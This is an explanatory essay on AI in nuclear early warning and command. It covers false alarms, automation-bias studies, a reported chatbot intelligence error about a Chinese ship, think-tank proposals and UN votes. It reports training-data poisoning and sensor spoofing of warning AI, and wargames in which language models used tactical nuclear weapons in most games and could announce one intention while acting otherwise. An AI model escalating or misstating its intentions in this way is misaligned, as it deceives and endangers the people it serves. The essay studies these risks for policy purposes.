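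People also bring their own errors to the decision. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, lists overconfidence, the planning fallacy (expecting one's plans to go faster and better than such plans usually do), the illusion of validity (too much faith in one's reading of the evidence) and the prominence effect (letting one salient goal crowd out the rest). She thinks these errors matter most in personal dictatorships, where few institutions restrain the leader. Several newer nuclear powers have such governments.

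### Two American alarms and a Soviet program

American officers faced more alarming displays than Petrov's and had an easier way to check them. On 9 November 1979, data from an exercise got into NORAD's live warning computers, and screens at several command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. Fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Within minutes, officers had contacted the radar and satellite stations directly and learned that none had detected anything. In June 1980, the faulty chip mentioned earlier put stray digits into messages that should have reported zero missiles. Bomber crews started their engines, but the numbers on the displays kept changing in ways that made no sense, and the sensors again showed nothing.

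In both American alarms, the fault lay between the sensors and the screen, so officers could expose it by checking the sensors directly. In Petrov's case the sensor itself was at fault, which is why so much depended on his judgment. The American alarms are therefore the better model for system designers, because resolving them took a second source of evidence and the time to consult it rather than an exceptional officer.

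The Soviet program RYAN went wrong without any technical fault. RYAN, named from the Russian for a nuclear missile attack, combined a worldwide intelligence operation, begun in 1981, with a computer model that was supposed to show when the United States might strike. According to a 1990 report by an American presidential intelligence board, the model used about 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data. It set American power at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45, well below what the model's users considered safe.

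Meanwhile Moscow told KGB officers abroad to look for signs of war preparations, such as lights burning late in government offices or blood drives. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, said that he and his colleagues reported these signs because Moscow had asked for them, though they did not believe the signs meant anything. Moscow then treated the reports as evidence. A human analyst who shared the leaders' fears might have reached the same conclusion from the same material, but the computer's precise score made the conclusion look like a measurement. A more powerful computer would not have helped, because the bias was in what people chose to collect.

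### When an alarm is probably real

How far an officer should believe an alarm depends on how likely an attack was beforehand as well as on the quality of the machine. The following figures are invented to show how. Suppose that the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, that the system detects practically every attack, and that on a day without one it gives a false alarm with a chance of 1 in 1,000. In 100,000 days there will be about one attack and 100 false alarms. The chance that an alarm is real is

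0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.001) ≈ 0.01,

or about 1 per cent, although the machine is right on 999 days out of 1,000.

Now suppose that a crisis raises the daily chance of attack to 1 per cent. The machine is the same, but the result becomes

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.91.

The same alarm is now real about 91 per cent of the time. Almost all the difference comes from an estimate of the enemy's intentions, which no warning satellite can measure. Leaders who overestimate the danger, as RYAN's users did, will believe false alarms for reasons that look statistically sound.

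Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles fits into the same calculation. If only one real attack in 100 would begin with as few as five missiles, while false alarms nearly always show just a few, then even in the crisis a five-missile alarm would be real only about 9 per cent of the time. His argument depended on his being right about how the Americans would attack, and would have misled him if they had planned to open with a handful of missiles aimed at Moscow.

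A much better machine would put the officer in an awkward position. If the daily chance of a false alarm fell to 1 in 100,000, one would occur about every 270 years, and an officer could serve a whole career without seeing any. That experience would give the officer every reason to trust the machine, yet an alarm on an ordinary day would still be as likely to be false as real.

A second sensor helps greatly if it fails for different reasons than the first. If two sensors each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000 and their errors are unrelated, an alarm from both on an ordinary day is real about 91 per cent of the time. If a tenth of the events that trigger a false alarm in one sensor also trigger one in the other, the figure drops to about 9 per cent. When software merges many feeds into one assessment, the officer may not be able to tell whether the sensors' errors are related.

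### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough automation bias. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students using it noticed the event 59 per cent of the time, while students without an aid noticed the same events 97 per cent of the time.

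The largest study in a security setting is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, which Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published in 2024. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants first made their own identification. Some then received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system, with a description of how well tested the source was, and could change their answer.

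People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the advice. Those who knew a little about AI were the most prone to rely on the advice too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Participants also relied more on advice when the task was hard and when the description made the source sound competent. These results are encouraging about training, but a short course might move an officer from too much doubt to too much trust. The participants were members of the public who faced no consequences for misidentifying an aircraft.

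Two studies from 2025 tested how medical experts respond to AI advice. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of AI training, six written cases to diagnose with suggestions from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received suggestions with errors planted in three of the six cases. They scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for those who received correct advice. Emely Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI. The AI improved their performance overall, but in 7 per cent of cases it led them to abandon a correct estimate for a wrong one. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them worse.

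In the pathology study, experts did better on average with the machine, and a hospital can reasonably accept a few new errors if the machine prevents many more. A nuclear command cannot rely on a better average, because a single error may be enough to start a war. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, reviews evidence from aviation, medicine and civil nuclear safety and concludes that experts who use accurate systems check less for themselves, consider fewer explanations and become worse at noticing when the system fails. He attributes this to how organisations work, so a more accurate model would not fix it.

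No experiment has tested serving warning officers with an alarm they believed to be real. The nearest evidence comes from conventional war. Keating cites reporting by *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that identified suspected Hamas members, despite evidence that it was wrong in as many as 10 per cent of cases.

### Distrusting a machine that is right

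An officer can also dismiss a real warning. Shortly after seven on the morning of 7 December 1941, two privates at a radar station on Oahu, Hawaii, detected a large formation of aircraft approaching from the north. They telephoned Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, who knew that American bombers were due from California and told them not to worry. The aircraft were Japanese, and they attacked Pearl Harbor within the hour. Tyler had weighed the report from a new and unfamiliar sensor against what he knew of the wider situation, which is what admirers of Petrov want an officer to do.

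Seeing a machine make errors can make such distrust worse. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let people choose whether to bet money on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen its mistakes, were less willing to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person. Operators of a warning system that gave a false alarm every few years might likewise learn to ignore it.

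For a state whose submarines could still retaliate, dismissing a real alarm is less dangerous than acting on a false one, but a state that fears a decapitating strike has less reason to believe this.

### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen's CNN report, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), described an error that went much further through a chain of command than Petrov's alarm did. In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Commanders prepared to intercept the ship.

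An analyst at a special operations command had used a chatbot to assess intelligence from the ship's manifest. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026), which summarises CNN's reporting, states that the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. This may have done as much damage as the original error, because the familiar format gave readers no sign of how weak the underlying judgment was. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* notes that CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

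According to the CNN text in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), armed personnel were preparing to board a ship and aircraft were already flying when officials looked more closely at the report and found that AI had helped to produce it. CNN did not explain why they looked. One of its four anonymous sources called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". The last phrase is one person's opinion, and boarding a ship is far less serious than a nuclear launch. Still, nobody who prepared the operation seems to have asked where the claim came from until the final stage.

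Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs wargames at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad analysts had always failed to explain where their information came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident while seeing less of the source. The incident also poses a problem for people who would keep AI out of launch decisions but welcome it in intelligence work. O'Brien's example of a good use was software that would have connected a Soviet ship with nuclear cargo in 1962. The chatbot made the same kind of connection about a ship that had no such cargo. The people who acted on it had hours or days to check, while a president facing a missile alarm would have minutes.

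### When the information is accurate

Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that accurate AI would not remove the problem. They start from psychic numbing, the failure of people's feelings to keep pace with the number of victims. Leaders also fix on an immediate goal, such as saving troops, and neglect larger consequences that are harder to picture, such as famine after a nuclear war. AI adds warnings, images and interpretations faster than anyone can absorb them. In one of their hypothetical cases, AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and the danger starts with how a worried official interprets the movement.

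Their main evidence is a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win, but that a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner, with no more American troops killed. In the group told that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 per cent preferred it to continuing the war. In the group told that it would kill 2 million, 27.6 per cent still preferred it. When the researchers later showed participants both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for using a nuclear weapon of some kind rose to 40 per cent because the smaller strike now looked moderate.

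The experiment involved no AI, and its participants were members of the public answering a questionnaire, not a president with advisers. But it shows that people given correct casualty figures can change their minds because of which other options are listed. Decision-support software that drafts or ranks options would have that influence over a leader even if it made no factual errors. Slovic and Lin have a similar worry about a current Pentagon review meant to give the president more nuclear options in a crisis.

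## What SIPRI, ELN and NTI conclude, and what governments have promised

Slovic and Lin worry about software that could sway a president without making a factual error. Researchers at three organisations that advise governments on nuclear risk have similar concerns: SIPRI in Stockholm, the European Leadership Network (ELN) in London and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) in Washington. All three now consider risks well beyond a machine launching nuclear weapons. Governments have promised less than these researchers want, and the wording of their promises differs in important ways.

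### What each organisation examined

In June 2020 Vincent Boulanin and four colleagues at SIPRI surveyed how machine learning might affect nuclear forces, from early warning to delivery. They warned that a state afraid of falling behind its rivals might install AI before it was reliable, even if those rivals had made little progress.

By June 2025 SIPRI's researchers were also looking at AI outside the nuclear forces. A paper that month by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer starts from entanglement, the sharing of equipment between nuclear and conventional forces. American early-warning satellites detect both kinds of attack, and Russia's Iskander launchers fire missiles that can carry either kind of warhead. If a state used AI in a cyberattack on such a satellite, the victim might respond as though its nuclear deterrent were the target. Ukraine has already used AI-enabled drones against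 Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar.

Chernavskikh and Palayer also consider AI that helps a state find and destroy an enemy's mobile launchers or submarines. A government that expected to lose its weapons this way might use them first. Chernavskikh and Palayer think large arsenals will remain survivable in the near term, because hitting hardened and scattered targets still takes many weapons. India, Pakistan and North Korea have smaller forces and therefore more reason to worry. Alert levels also matter. Russia and the United States can launch within minutes, while China and India usually store warheads apart from their launchers and would have more time to discover a mistake.

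An earlier SIPRI paper, by Fei Su, Chernavskikh and Wilfred Wan, covered governance in March 2025. The June paper recommends working through specific crisis scenarios to identify which existing measures need changing. Its suggestions include training standards for users, cross-checks between independent sources, hotlines and advance notifications. The argument is careful, but it relies on reasoning about mechanisms because no AI system has yet been decisive in a nuclear crisis.

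ELN's *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) compared the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT): China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States. All five were investing in military AI. The three Western powers had promised in writing to keep people involved in nuclear decisions. Russia and China had published much less, so the comparison relies more on outside experts for those two.

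Saltini proposed that the five quickly agree to a moratorium on putting high-risk AI models into NC3, to last until they had a shared framework for judging the risks. For less risky models, officials would discuss how to keep human control while unofficial experts worked on the technical methods. Governments would need a definition of "high-risk" to start the moratorium but would only agree on one at the end, so Saltini offered a provisional framework based on the type of model. In a 2025 brief for the network, she again described the faults of current models, including invented facts, opaque reasoning and vulnerability to hackers.

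The most recent statement from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), by Isabelle Williams, a senior director there. Williams considers human control a necessary but insufficient test. A president may keep full legal authority and still depend on AI-produced assessments, or have too little time to do anything but trust them. She writes that AI is already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise, but her examples come from the conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran, so they show more clearly what nuclear planners could use than what they have installed.

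### What a fail-safe review checks

Williams's remedy is the fail-safe review, a periodic, independent examination of anything that could lead to a nuclear weapon being used by accident, by misjudgment or without authority. Reviewers trace each way a launch could happen and look for points where a false warning, a broken communications link, a stolen code or a disobedient crew could cause one. The United States held such a review in the early 1990s, led by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. One result was a coded lock on the launch controls of missile submarines, whose crews had previously been physically able to fire without a code from shore.

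According to Williams, AI undermines three assumptions behind the older reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment is central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before relying on it. Reviewers would therefore have to find every place where a model's output enters the chain, including through intelligence reports from outside the nuclear forces. They would also need to know whether an officer can still see the raw data, whether the crew can work without the model, and what changes when a supplier updates it. In the case of the Chinese ship, such a review might have caught the missing label on an AI-written report.

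A fail-safe review is the most practical of the three organisations' proposals because a government can carry it out without a rival's agreement. But the findings would be among a state's most secret documents, so a review might make Russia's forces safer without giving Washington any way to know.

### Uses in order of risk

An AI system becomes more dangerous as its output gets closer to a launch order and people have less time to correct it. By that measure, maintenance is the safest use. Software can predict which parts of a missile or radio are about to fail, and a technician can inspect them before acting. Cyber defence, where AI can pick out an intrusion among millions of ordinary events, is also fairly safe. But a defensive program that isolates a suspicious computer could cut a communication link during a crisis, and in a system like Perimeter, a lost link is one of the conditions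 for retaliation.

In sensor analysis, AI could reduce false tracks and compare data from more instruments than a crew can watch. In *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, published in January 2026 by RSIS, a Singapore research school, Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani point out that engineers have few benchmarks for judging such a system and little real data for training it. An enemy could feed the sensors false signals, or poison the training data by slipping in false examples that teach the program to ignore a particular threat. Poisoning may be impossible to notice until the threat appears.

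AI used for threat assessment would estimate what an enemy intends. Chernavskikh and Palayer distinguish puzzles, which can be solved with more data, from mysteries, which may remain unsolved even with more data. Where a ballistic missile will land is a puzzle because physics determines it, while a government's resolve is a mystery. The claimed benefit of AI is that it could find patterns across more intelligence than any analyst can read. In the earlier false-alarm calculations, a signal's credibility depended mostly on the estimated chance of an attack. A threat-assessment program supplies that estimate, so an overestimate can make a false alarm look convincing even when every sensor is working normally.

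Software that suggests options might save a president minutes by ruling out plans that would not work, but it might also present an invented or badly reasoned option in polished prose. Chernavskikh and Palayer note that the layout and phrasing of an output can affect a leader's choice, and that leaders may be unable to find out why an opaque model recommended one plan. Automation bias makes these problems worse, especially under time pressure. Hackers who could not send a launch order might still change the options the president sees.

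Automated launch is the most dangerous use. It could in principle allow retaliation after a decapitation strike, but every fault described above would directly affect a launch order that nobody could recall.

The ranking omits targeting programs for conventional missiles, even though, by Chernavskikh and Palayer's reasoning, such a program could frighten an enemy into launching first. Governments that regulate only the software inside NC3 would leave these programs unregulated.

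### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how language models behave when they make the decisions themselves. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed its opponent, forecast the next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

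At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games, and no model surrendered or gave in completely. Full strategic war was rare, though, and the results depended on the rules. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but became far more aggressive in games with a known deadline. This is relevant to early warning because leaders also face a deadline when they respond to a missile warning.

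Such games are weak evidence about real command. No government proposes to let a chatbot make a president's decisions, and Payne does not expect one to. The models faced no consequences, were offered nuclear strikes as an option on every turn, and had learned from strategy and fiction in which crises tend to escalate. All three models have since been superseded. The study had no human players, so the 95 per cent figure cannot show that machines are more warlike than people would be under the same rules.

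An earlier study that SIPRI cites, by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024), has the same limitation. The experiment had eight imaginary nations, all run by language models, and no human players, yet Chernavskikh and Palayer describe it as finding that models chose more escalatory options than human participants. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues did compare language models with humans, using 214 national-security experts and a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Models and experts agreed broadly on strategy but differed in many particular actions, and the models' behaviour changed with their instructions.

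These experiments are a good reason to keep language models from making launch decisions, though hardly anyone wanted models to make them. The experiments did not measure whether a model's escalatory advice would change the mind of a person who could reject it, which is the main question about using models for decision support.

### The case for careful adoption

Refusing AI altogether would also rule out tools that could make nuclear command safer. A misplaced exercise tape and a faulty chip caused the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, and software that recognised either fault would have helped. Herbert Lin, Slovic's co-author, argued in the *Texas National Security Review* in 2025 that planners should weigh the benefit of each use separately against the harm an error could do. This is consistent with his worry about option lists, because a tool that schedules repairs has little in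 common with one that ranks nuclear strikes, even if both are called AI.

Shanahan, the general who answered "No" to the dead hand in 2019, has reached a similar position. He still opposes any role for AI in the decision to launch, but in *Arms Control Today* in September 2025 he accepted that it could help elsewhere in NC3 if engineers tested each application rigorously. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also wrote in 2024 that AI might improve information handling while remaining unreliable in unfamiliar situations.

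US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, intends to use AI on roughly these terms. In October 2024 its then commander, General Anthony Cotton, said that AI would enhance the command's decision-making but must never make the decisions. He wanted it to sort the growing volume of data to give leaders more time. That time helps only if leaders use it to check the assessment, and the president gains nothing if a faster assessment leads everyone to expect a faster answer.

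The case for careful adoption is stronger than the case against it for maintenance and for checking sensors against one another, where people can measure and correct errors. It is much weaker for assessing threats and suggesting options, because no test can establish how well a program assesses an enemy's intentions in a nuclear crisis.

### Four promises

France, Britain and the United States made the broadest promise of any nuclear powers in July 2022, in a working paper for that year's NPT review conference. They promised to preserve "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and intelligence as well as launch. But each government decides for itself whether a program that filters satellite data counts as "critical". The paper is a political statement with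 no legal force.

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in Lima, affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This matters because it was China's first such commitment with the United States. But the two governments signed no agreement and each reported the affirmation in its own summary, and a later leader can abandon it. It is also narrower than the 2022 promise because it omits the information on which a leader decides. Nor does it specify when the leader must decide, so someone could argue that even Lowther and McGiffin's scheme, with its responses approved in advance, keeps the decision under human control.

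Section 1638 of the American defence authorisation act for 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024, declares it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". A dead hand that carried out a stored order by itself would violate that principle. The provision has more weight than a summit statement because it is part of a statute, but it includes no penalties or inspections, and Congress can repeal it. It also protects the execution of a decision more clearly than the information used to make it.

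The fourth text comes mainly from states without nuclear weapons. In UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), states demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over NC3 systems, including any that use AI. They also urged the nuclear powers to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The demand covers all of NC3, so it goes further than the Biden–Xi statement, but it does not define control or oversight. The resolution is not legally binding.

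### How the nuclear powers voted

The resolution passed on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China, India and Pakistan abstained. The First Committee, which handles disarmament, had approved it on 6 November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, as Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

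No nuclear-armed state voted for the text, even though several had already made promises that overlapped with it. Mennesson and Harjani report that France, Britain and the United States objected that it did not mention the possible benefits of AI for nuclear command. Pakistan thought it left out risks outside NC3 and differences between national systems, a complaint close to SIPRI's. The votes therefore show that these governments would rather describe their own restraint than have other states define it, not that they want automated launch.

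Russia said that the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves before the General Assembly took it up. It was blunter about a companion resolution on military AI in general. In the UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate calls it unacceptable to exaggerate the risks and says that AI in weapons can reduce errors and miscalculation. SIPRI lists explicit nuclear promises from just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states, but none from Russia, which is more troubling because Russia is secretive about Perimeter.

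China's position is more mixed. It accepted human control in the statement with Biden but then abstained on the resolution, for reasons that Mennesson and Harjani consider similar to those of the other nuclear powers. It has less need to launch quickly because its declared policy is never to use nuclear weapons first. SIPRI's researchers think that fear of increasingly autonomous American conventional weapons is probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up, so a promise limited to nuclear command would not remove that motive.

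Diplomacy in 2026 has produced more appeals than commitments. The NPT review conference ended without an agreed document. At UN exchanges in Geneva on military AI, many participants insisted that people must make decisions on nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. In November Mexico's foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, promoted his country's initiative to keep AI from deciding on the use of weapons of mass destruction (Luna, 2026, *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*). At a UN conference on 4 December, the 75 countries committed to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nuclear powers to keep their weapons under human control (Lederer, 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

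### Whether anyone could check

None of the four texts provides for verification, and software is much harder to verify than missiles. Satellite images can show a silo but not which program filters a warning message. Inspectors would need access to code that is some of the most sensitive material a state owns, and engineers could replace it after the inspection.

A promise not to automate launch would be easier to check than a promise about AI in decision support. A state could show foreign visitors a launch console that requires two people to turn keys, though it could not easily prove that no other route existed. It would have far more trouble showing how much AI had contributed to the assessment those two people, or their president, had received. The promise on launch is also the one governments least want to break. They do want to expand the use of AI in decision support, and there outsiders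 would have to rely mostly on what each state chose to disclose.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and the checking it provided has lapsed. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) nevertheless finds AI in the nuclear domain a more promising subject for agreement than many other nuclear or AI questions, partly because concern about AI has already led to modest cooperation. As a first step that would need no inspectors, the resolution asks nuclear states to publish their rules on human control and voluntarily explain how they apply them. Rivals could not confirm these accounts, but they could compare them with later statements, budgets and exercises, and ask about the differences.
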